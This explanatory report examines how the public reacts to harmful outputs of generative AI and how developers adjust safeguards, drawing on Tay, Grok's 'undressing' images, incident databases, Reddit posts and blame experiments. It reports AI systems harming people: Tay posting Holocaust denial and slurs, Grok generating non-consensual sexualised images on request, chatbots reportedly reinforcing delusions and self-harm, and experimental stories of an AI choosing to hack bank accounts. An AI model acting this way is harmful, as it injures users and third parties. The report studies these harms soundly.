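# Public reaction to harmful outputs of generative AI and its effect on developers' safeguards

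## What are harmful outputs, public reactions and safeguards?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A harmful output injures someone, helps someone injure others, or seems offensive or dangerous to many people. A model's developer is the company that builds it, and its deployer is the company that offers it to the public, though one company often does both. A safeguard is anything a developer does to prevent or limit harmful outputs, such as changing how it trains the model or setting an age limit on the product. An outcry is a burst of public condemnation of a particular output or product, online and in the press. Developers sometimes change their safeguards after an outcry.

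### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager and had its own Twitter account. Tay drew on anonymised public data and the work of a team that included improvisational comedians, according to the BBC's *Microsoft chatbot is taught to swear on Twitter*, and it kept learning from its conversations with users. Within hours it was posting tweets that denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. Some of these posts came from a "repeat after me" function, which let users make Tay post slurs they had typed. Tay produced others without that function, as when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened and it answered that it was made up.

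*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, posted a screenshot of a tweet in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay called her a "whore". She said the designers should have asked how someone could use the bot to hurt people. Other users objected to Microsoft stepping in. Followers noticed that the company seemed to be editing Tay's tweets, and one of them started a #justicefortay campaign to let the bot "learn for herself".

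Tay signed off just after midnight on 24 March, about sixteen hours after its launch. eWeek reported that the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. Ingram's article came out late the same morning, after Tay had stopped posting, so coverage of that kind can hardly have caused the withdrawal. Complaints on Twitter or Microsoft's own monitoring may have caused it.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. The company first called some of the replies "inappropriate" and said they reflected the conversations people were having with the bot. In a second statement, which appeared in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry". Vanian (2016) reported the apology the same day in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its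 Offensive Chat Bot*. Microsoft put Tay back online by accident on 30 March and soon withdrew it again. In December it released a successor, Zo, with tighter limits on what it would discuss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* includes a 2018 headline that calls Zo "politically correct" and "even worse" than Tay.

A complete case has seven steps. A model produces a harmful output, someone notices it and makes it public, and people decide who is to blame. The case then spreads through forums and the press, which may lead to pressure from users, investors, officials or courts. If the developer changes the product, the change has results of its own, which can include complaints that the product has become useless. Few cases go through all seven steps, and the steps can happen in a different order. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay before most of the press had written about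 it.

### Why developers cannot list the outputs in advance

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, predicts the next word from the words before it. It gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can bring different answers. Many image generators instead start from random visual noise and remove it in small steps, steering each step towards the user's description. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), an explainer from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, says that a language model has no awareness of truth or harm and that, without safeguards, it will readily produce stereotypes, falsehoods or instructions for a crime.

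In both cases, there is no store of finished answers that the developer could read before launch. No one can test every possible request either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-word strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Developers can test only a sample of possible requests, so they miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A team that tries 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A product that handles 100 million requests a day will produce about a hundred such answers in that time, and any user who receives one can take a screenshot.

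### Where a safeguard can sit

After the Tay incident, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested, and Ingram repeated, that Microsoft could have blocked certain terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had staff check Tay's posts for the first few days, which would have slowed its answers. Ingram thought Microsoft had set no filter on racist terms. Microsoft maintained that it had built in filtering, and Tay did give canned replies on a few charged subjects. Azhar's suggestions apply to different layers of the product, which differ considerably in how fast a developer can change them and how much they inconvenience ordinary users.

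Training is the deepest layer. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to certain requests. Preparing the examples, retraining and retesting usually takes weeks or months. A rollback, which restores the version before an update, is much quicker but helps only if that version was better. Training is also imprecise. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisons may refuse to tell a parent which garden plants are toxic. Refusing harmless requests because a safeguard is too broad is called over-refusal.

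The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Developers can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, but each line applies to every user, and an instruction aimed at one topic can make answers on related topics evasive or odd. After xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks, Full Fact argued that xAI's focus on prompts rather than training data would change little beyond the model's style. It also argued that prompts are very hard to test because no engineer can consider every combination of inputs.

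Full Fact had more faith in filters, which are separate programs that check requests to a model or its answers and block some of them. A filter can be a list of forbidden phrases or a smaller language model. Developers can add a phrase to a list within minutes, but a new filtering model takes longer to build and check. How much a filter reduces usefulness depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be harmless.

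Product rules determine who can use which features. A company can switch off a feature within hours, but everyone who used it properly loses it too. Putting the feature behind a subscription is nearly as quick. This reduces the number of possible abusers and links each of them to a payment record, but it doesn't change what the model can do. Age limits take longer to introduce if the company verifies users' ages instead of just asking them to tick a box. Verification takes up adults' time and reduces their privacy, and some lose access because the check wrongly classifies them as underage.

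Account enforcement consists of warnings, suspensions and bans, and takes minutes in a single case. It happens only after the misuse, and a banned user can often open another account. Most users never experience it, but a mistake has serious consequences for the person affected. In July 2026, an automated moderation system at the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

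Before release, testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and the developer fixes what they find or delays the launch. The only downside for users is a longer wait. A developer can tighten these checks for its next model at any time, but that doesn't change the model already in use, and any round of testing can miss failures that occur only rarely.

When a company announces a fix a day or two after an outcry, the fix is very likely a new prompt, a filter rule, a removed feature or a rollback, because the company has not had time to retrain and retest a model.

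### Three kinds of harmful output

Generative AI models sometimes produce harmful outputs that nobody asked for. According to Atherton's roundup of new cases, in 2026 Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister as fake while rumours of his death were circulating. A legal research tool reportedly produced made-up quotations that ended up in a court case. The users in such cases wanted a correct answer, so the problem calls for better training and testing rather than banning accounts.

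In other cases a user asks for harmful output and the system produces it. Atherton's examples include a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call, a school stabbing in Finland whose planner reportedly used ChatGPT, and non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), which is AI-made sexualised pictures of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. Filters and account enforcement can target this kind of misuse, but many harmful requests look innocent on their own, and a voice-cloning tool works the same way for a film studio as for a fraudster.

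Harm to a vulnerable user in a long private conversation is the hardest kind for outsiders to see, because nobody else is there to take a screenshot. Atherton lists a California man whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide, and an eleven-year-old reportedly exposed to sexual and self-harm content by chatbots on the companion service Character.AI. Since no single message has to be shocking, a filter that checks messages one at a time can pass all of them even when the conversation as a whole does damage.

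A real case can fall into more than one of these categories. Tay's reply about the Holocaust was misbehaviour in answer to a plain question, whereas the slurs it repeated on command were harm on request. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written for a public archive of reported cases, divides cases slightly differently, into misuse, failure and security. Security covers cases in which an attacker exploits a weakness in the system, and one case can fall under several headings.

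In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by hand. Most arose from the way people used the system, and most harmed someone other than the user. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all types of AI found that the user was usually the one harmed. The newer figures should be read with some caution because Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed. They did so, for example, for a user whom a chatbot had persuaded to have a dog put down.

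### The incident databases

Much of the systematic evidence about harmful outputs comes from three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. All three rely mainly on press reports, so they seldom include harms that no outlet has covered.

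The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) modelled it on accident reporting in aviation. American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents to a federal agency, but no such duty covered AI when the database began, so the founders used published accounts. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant took a starting set of links, searched Google for their key words, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. It also advises readers to treat the collection as a record of "public incidents" and not of everything that has gone wrong. Since then, anyone has been able to submit reports through a web form, and editors review them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports in March 2025. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,618.

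The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what sources assert without ruling on whether it is true. They keep one record per event and add later articles, lawsuits and company statements to it. Tay is Incident 6, and its record has 28 reports and includes Lee's apology as Microsoft's response.

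Many harmful outputs do not meet this definition. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive chatbot answer should have some consequence to count as an incident, such as a user relying on it or suffering psychological injury. They also normally exclude failures that occur only in testing. In a watchdog test, journalists, campaigners or researchers put prepared requests to a product and publish the failures. Such a test would therefore usually count as an "issue", the AIID's term for a harm that has not yet occurred or become known.

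Volunteers run the AIAAIC repository, which also takes submissions from the public and draws mainly on news and trade media. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Li and colleagues, requires a sudden event that "becomes public". Li and colleagues point out that both collections treat an incident as a single event and are unlikely to capture harm that builds up gradually. A long, damaging conversation with a chatbot is therefore hard to record until it leads to an event with a clear date, such as a hospital admission or a death.

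The OECD's monitor selects its cases automatically, without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. One language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate case. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

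In early October 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many entries as the AIID. Most of that gap probably reflects the monitor's automated method and its inclusion of hazards. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study because it is curated automatically and uses a broader definition. The contents of a hand-built collection can also depend on what its editors happen to find. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton found by working back through the local press after coming across reports of faked election videos.

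## Why do some harmful outputs cause an outcry while most go unnoticed?

People never hear about most harmful outputs, so they can't react to them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare the route into a public incident database to a funnel with six stages, each of which loses some cases. Whether a recorded case causes an outcry also depends on how people feel about it.

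### How a case becomes public

A harmful output has to pass several steps before it appears in an incident database, and cases can drop out at each one. First, someone has to be able to notice the harm. A person who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine may feel worse without ever suspecting the advice. Someone then has to recognise that an AI system was at fault. The family in a fake kidnapping call may not realise that software cloned the voice they heard. Next, someone has to make a record that survives, such as a screenshot, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. Finally, the report has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

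Cases can easily go undisclosed because victims and companies both have reasons to keep quiet. The consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people in Britain about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made pictures, videos or recordings of real people. According to Jacob Paul of LBC, 7% said someone had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and only 51% of those had told the police. Companies have few legal duties to disclose incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act makes some companies report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require anyone to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and it does not require public disclosure either.

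A small group of people also strongly influences which incidents the AIID records. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors came across an article about an incident and then submitted it, so a case that nobody in this group reads about may well go unrecorded.

The paper lists several biases that affect which harms reach the database, including media interest, language, and whether the victim is able to speak up. Their effects multiply because a case has to pass all six stages. A harm with an 80% chance of passing each stage would reach the database about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). With a 40% chance at each stage, it would get there about 0.4% of the time, a rate 64 times lower.

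Mengesha and colleagues sort cases by how likely they are to attract public attention, using judgement without numerical estimates. The harms they rate as likely to do so are sudden, dramatic and new, plainly involve AI, and affect an English-speaking individual who has the means to complain. One of their examples is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company. Another is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.

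Cases with a moderate chance of public attention leave a record but are held up by problems with attribution or disclosure. Examples are algorithmic discrimination that comes to light through a lawsuit and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep secret. Slow and diffuse harms have a low chance, especially where they affect poorer or more remote groups. A hypothetical example in the paper is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

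Many harmful outputs can go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users and estimated that there were about 12 million such conversations in 2025. They then used OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesired answers to estimate that there were about 4 million bad responses. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 12 matching entries for that year, and only six of them described individual cases.

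The estimate of 4 million is rough and may be much too high. It applies ChatGPT's error rates to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured those rates on conversations it considered challenging. Also, a bad answer does not always lead to an injury. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations, compared with a dozen entries.

Li and colleagues suspected a similar bias in the incidents they studied, with press-based collections over-reporting sensational or easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, and under-reporting problems in how companies build and test their models. They attributed 198 of their 499 incidents to malicious use and only 13 to failed safety guardrails. Malicious use may really be that much more common, but outsiders can also see a fake video far more easily than a company's test results.

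### What people complain about on Reddit

People can describe a harm on a forum without waiting for a journalist to take an interest. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026), a study led by Google, searched Reddit's discussion forums for such descriptions. The researchers sampled two months of posts from across the site and picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They then collected 5.7 million posts from those forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and filtered them with one of Google's language models. They left out comments and very short posts.

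The model kept about 575,000 posts, or one in ten. This proportion does not apply to Reddit as a whole, because the team chose forums where such posts were common. The model then sorted the posts into categories it had derived from them. A post could belong to several categories, so the shares below overlap.

| Category | Posts | Share of the 575,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% |
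| – minor annoyances | 99,458 | 17% |
| Hallucinations (false or made-up information) and other errors | 94,005 | 16% |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% |
| – anxiety about AI and the future | 40,959 | 7% |
| – severe mental health crises and self-harm | 5,393 | 0.9% |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% |
| – deepfake abuse | 14,929 | 2.6% |

Many of these posts are routine complaints about a product. Frustration is the most common harm partly because people who describe another harm are usually frustrated as well. Half of the posts about psychological distress express worry about AI in general, such as the fear of losing a career to it, and a smaller number mourn a chatbot companion that a company changed or withdrew. Deepfake abuse and severe mental health crises, which have led to some of the best-known outcries, together account for less than 4% of the posts.

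The filter let in many irrelevant posts. Two researchers checked 50 posts that it had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 were about AI harm, a precision of 0.70, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the collection probably do not belong there. Rowe and colleagues also report a recall (the share of relevant posts that the filter found) of 0.97, which is probably too high for the full collection. The figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. The filter rejected more than 5 million posts overall, so it may have missed about 100,000 relevant ones, which would put recall nearer 80%, though an estimate based on a single post is very uncertain.

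Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues do not present their results as the views of the wider public. Since sexual deepfakes mostly target women, the number of posts may understate how common deepfake abuse is. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the writer, whereas most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied harmed someone other than the user. People seem to post on Reddit about their own bad experiences, while the press focuses more on what users do to others.

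### Attitudes to synthetic intimate images

Psychologists call anger at someone who has broken a moral rule "moral outrage". Media scholars use the term "news values" for the qualities that lead editors to choose one story over another, such as surprise or a famous name. Both ideas suggest reasons why some harmful outputs provoke a stronger reaction than others, although neither was developed for AI. The direct evidence comes mostly from surveys, and much of it concerns non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII). Surveys measure disapproval, and it is easier to express disapproval in a survey than to complain publicly.

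People already strongly disapproved of non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) in 2024. Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making these without their consent and objected even more to sharing them, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such material. Henry, Beard and Berryessa (2024), in *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*, surveyed more than 16,000 people. Respondents in every country, especially women, considered NSII harmful, although awareness of it was low.

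Later surveys show that people's judgement depends on the details of the case. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) presented short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents condemned sexual deepfakes of an intimate partner more severely than those of a celebrity. They also considered images meant for distribution more unacceptable than images for private use.

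Whether an output involves children also matters. In early 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to "undress" photographs of women and, in some reported cases, of children. Grok typically put them in bikinis or underwear. At the time, YouGov found that 96% of Britons thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate such images of children, and 87% said the same about images of adults. YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026) show that in April, 76% of US adults opposed "undressed" images of real adults and 11% accepted them.

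The Crest Advisory survey seems to contradict this, since a quarter of its British respondents felt unconcerned or neutral about people creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. Paul's article describes them as seeing nothing wrong with it, which overstates a neutral answer. YouGov also asked a different question, about what companies should be allowed to do, and people may be quicker to restrict a company than to condemn another person.

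People object to many kinds of harmful output about equally when pollsters ask, so other features must help to explain why only some cause an outcry. In the British YouGov poll, more than nine in ten people also wanted AI tools to refuse to give instructions for self-harm or for making weapons. In the American poll, 76% opposed weapons instructions, the same share as for "undressed" images.

### Other features that provoke a reaction

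An identifiable victim is one feature that makes an outcry more likely. The public learned about chatbots and suicide mainly from stories about particular people, often teenagers, and from their families' lawsuits. The 4 million bad answers are an estimate in a research paper, and no one can picture the people involved. A victim who speaks out can also explain why the output was harmful, as Zoe Quinn did when Tay insulted her.

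A victim's fame probably draws attention to a deepfake without drawing more sympathy. People judge a deepfake of a partner more harshly than one of a celebrity, but the one of a celebrity is more likely to make the news. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) found that most of 1,403 people in Britain knew what a deepfake was, whereas 71% of respondents to an international survey in 2022 did not. The paper suggests that fakes of politicians and of celebrities such as Taylor Swift may have raised awareness. The two surveys had different samples, so the comparison is rough.

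Novelty probably matters because only the earliest cases of a harm show people that it is possible. The harm can continue after it has stopped being news. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok generated an image between 19 February and 27 March 2026, weeks after the outcry began. About 3% of the conversations still produced NSII, and the problem persisted throughout the period.

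A harmful output is also more likely to cause an outcry if people can be shown all of it at once. A reader can take in a screenshot of one of Tay's tweets in a few seconds. But some of the people who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots had exchanged thousands of messages with them. A journalist has to select from those messages, and the company can reply that the selection is misleading. Newspapers cannot print most sexual deepfakes, but they can describe one in a sentence that any reader will understand.

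An output that others can easily reproduce is harder for a company to dismiss. A single screenshot may show a very rare failure or even be a forgery, but neither explanation is plausible if hundreds of people make the same request and get the same kind of result. Reproducing an output also gives reporters a story when no victim has come forward. Three of the AIID's 12 matching entries on self-harm for 2025 were reports of safety tests, in which the testers themselves had got chatbots to give harmful answers.

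Signs that a company knew about a problem can make an accident look deliberate. Futurism's *We All Hate This* reports that while the Grok images were spreading, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, joked that the affair was "way funnier" than the trends other chatbots had started, and that xAI had issued no official statement about the images. X had warned users against making illegal content, and Musk had said that they would face consequences for it, but his joke could easily make these warnings seem insincere.

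It is hard to tell how much the joke added to the anger. Musk was already unpopular in Britain, where 73% of people had an unfavourable view of him in YouGov's poll, about the same as in the previous September. Some of the people who condemned Grok may therefore have been ready to think the worst of the company, which would make an outcry more likely than for a little-known developer.

### Grok and "nudify" apps

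"Nudify" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. They do much the same kind of harm as Grok did on X, and a single image from one of them may be worse for the victim, because Grok had guardrails against full nudity. Yet Grok caused an international outcry within weeks, while most uses of nudify apps attract no attention outside the victim's circle.

Many people had been affected by NSII before Grok gained its image-editing feature in December 2025. In the ten-country survey by Henry, Beard and Berryessa, published in 2024, 2.2% of respondents, about 350 people, said they had been victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that schools have reported pupils using nudify apps on their classmates, most of them girls. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,314 US teenagers. Nearly one in five had made sexualised AI images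 or knew someone who had, and almost two-thirds of that group said the images involved people they knew.

Both harms are sexual, have individual victims and can involve children, so these features cannot account for the difference in reaction. How public the images were probably explains more. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that someone traditionally had to take: find a tool, get hold of a photograph, make the image in private, and then distribute it elsewhere. Grok combined them in one public exchange on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the result in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

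Journalists and campaigners could also see Grok's posts and estimate how many contained sexualised images. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that just over three million contained sexualised images of men, women or children. No one could make a similar estimate for private apps, whose images may never leave the user's phone.

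The victim of a nudify app may not find out that an image exists. If she does, she may not want to tell anyone, and schools have good reason to protect pupils' privacy. Only 20% of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had discussed sexual deepfakes with a trusted adult. Each case looks like a local matter, and the app often belongs to a company that readers have never heard of. Grok, by contrast, belonged to one of the most famous people in the world, and it produced the images in a new way.

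Scale also played a part, so the comparison is imperfect. According to The New York Times, Grok produced more sexualised images in a few days than other websites had in their collections of sexualised deepfakes. A burst of that size would probably have drawn attention whoever owned the tool. But the focus on Grok left out other abuse, even on the same platform. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. He argues that the problem of non-consensual sexual images on X goes much further than Grok.

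## Whom do people blame?

When Grok made a picture on X that undressed a woman, a user had requested it and xAI had built the model. People who blame only the user will want X to ban him or the police to charge him. Demanding safeguards makes sense only if you think the developer could and should have prevented the picture. Companies therefore have an interest in how the public divides the blame, and X has placed it on users in its warnings about illegal content.

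Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read a short invented story and rate how much each party is to blame. Researchers can vary one detail of the story and see how the ratings change. But participants know exactly who did what, whereas people who see a screenshot of a harmful output rarely do.

### The path model of blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed the path model, in which people work out blame in steps. People first consider cause, because a party that did nothing to bring about the harm gets no blame. They then consider intention. Blame for intentional harm depends on the party's reasons, and blame for unintentional harm depends on whether the party had an obligation to prevent it and could have done so.

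*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes. The chatbot suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts and gives no warning. Suppose the friend eats the dish and ends up in hospital.

The chatbot, the user and the developer all helped cause the harm, though neither the user nor the developer intended it. The user had an obligation to be careful with a guest's food and could have read the cereal packet. The developer arguably had an obligation to test a product that gives advice about allergies, and could have added a warning. The chatbot is harder to judge because people disagree about whether a program can have intentions or obligations.

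New facts shift the blame by changing one of these answers. For example, if testers had reported the same mistake before launch, the developer clearly could have prevented it. This may be why people get angrier when a company seems to have known about a problem.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the model on invented cases involving generative AI and found that it predicted who got more blame much better than how much they got. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's role in the harm, then divided the fault between the victim, the user and the deployer. When the model ranked one party above another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But two parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points only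 37% of the time.

### Blame for the user, the AI and the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In every story, someone hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated the parties separately, so the scores did not have to add up to 100.

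| What happened in the story | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI set its own goal and chose to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

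Participants usually put more blame on the party that decided on the crime. The exception was the human who hacked on an AI's orders, perhaps because participants thought a person could have refused. They also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same decision, rating the human 94 and the AI 74 for choosing to hack. This suggests that people mostly blame the user when a chatbot produces something harmful on request, and blame the chatbot more when nobody asked for it.

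None of these stories mentioned the AI's developer, but Carro and Lagnado then wrote two versions that did. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that its AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the user only asked for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. They blamed the malicious user more than the developer, but thought the developer had been better able to foresee the harm.

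Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The drop was clear for the user who had only asked for money and smaller for the one who had ordered the crime. The first user's drop is more striking because the new story also had him leave the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse.

However, the drop may come at least partly from having more parties to rate, rather than from the developer in particular. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado left the developer out and described the AI as two programs, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money still fell from 50 to 28. The comparisons also used separately recruited groups, and participants who read about the developer were about nine years older on average than those who did not. Both developers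 in the stories were negligent, so the experiments didn't test how people judge a careful one.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

In an experiment that included companies that had done little wrong, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, taught them what legal fault means, and gave each two of four stories. The stories were about a fraudster who faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a user who passed an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, a confidential manuscript that leaked, and an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.

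About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so much more often for the manuscript and the deleted data, where the researchers had written that the deployer contributed to the harm, than for the kidnapping and the diet, where they had not. Jurors also largely spared the deployer in those last two stories. Among jurors who judged both, 93 of 106 verdicts gave the deployer no fault once the AI was excluded. People evidently do not blame a company just because its product was involved. In real cases, though, the company's contribution is often in dispute.

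Far fewer people seem to blame the AI here than in the hacking experiments, but the two designs are very different. Participants who rate each party separately can blame the AI without blaming anyone else less, while jurors who divide 100% of the fault have to take the AI's share from someone else. The jurors had also just learned a legal definition of fault, and the stories they judged were less extreme than one in which an AI decides to rob a bank.

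The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors who had started with the same division for the leaked manuscript ended up in different places:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
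| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of fault to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, while Juror C reduced the deployer's share and put more on the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), jurors moved some fault onto the victim, the user or both. That figure includes jurors like B, who arguably only rescaled the existing shares. If we count only shifts beyond rescaling, like Juror C's, the figure is 26 out of 95 (27%).

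One juror gave 65% of the fault to the AI that had deleted the data and none to the company, reasoning that the company was not directly involved. Another gave the AI's share to its maker, reasoning that a machine cannot be held accountable. Someone who thinks like the first juror could be furious about a chatbot without asking its developer to change anything.

Knowing the financial consequences made little difference to how jurors assigned fault. In the last round, some jurors learned of legal rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes who pays, such as a rule that a victim who is even 1% at fault gets no compensation. Among these jurors, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a rule.

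### Who should act

Ordinary users see a chatbot's answers but not the decisions that led to them. In August 2025 Li and colleagues, who had earlier sorted 499 real incidents, surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, many taken from reported incidents. Half the participants read only what someone was using Waso for and had to say what could go wrong.

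Most participants thought of bad answers. About 28% of the responses mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% mentioned hallucinations. Participants rarely brought up malicious use or the way companies collect and use data. In the path model's terms, they could see that the chatbot had caused a problem, but they knew little about what its developer could have done differently, such as which tests it could have run, and that makes it hard to blame the developer.

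Even so, many participants expected companies to act. When Li and colleagues asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI, 49% named governments or regulators, 47% named AI companies, 12% named users and 7% named the general public. Participants answered in their own words and could name several parties. About 30% wanted some form of shared responsibility. Participants often thought that companies were best placed to fix the problems because "they built it", and that governments were needed to make them do so.

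People can want a regulator to step in without thinking it caused the harm, so this result doesn't mean that half of Americans blame the government for bad chatbot answers. The sample was also unusual, since 93% of participants already used generative AI. Most scenarios put the participant in the user's place, which may have made people less inclined to see users as a source of harm. An earlier American survey, which Li and colleagues cite, found that people gave governments and individuals more responsibility for governing AI than corporations. That survey asked about governance rather than harms, which may account for some of the difference.

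### Anger at machines and at people

Companies may face less anger when software, rather than an employee, does something wrong. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported eight studies of biased hiring. In one of them, 770 Americans read about a technology company whose first round of screening systematically marked women down. Some read that a personnel specialist did the screening, and others that an algorithm did. On a scale of 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did.

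The gap seems to come from motive. Participants thought the algorithm less prejudiced than the specialist, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The researchers found no significant difference among the first 240 people they tested, so they enlarged the sample. That would be a reason to doubt the result if it stood alone, but five further experiments, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, had results in the same direction. People directly affected by a decision may react similarly. According to *For Me or Against Me?*, people who get an unfavourable decision consider it fairer and react less negatively when it comes from an AI.

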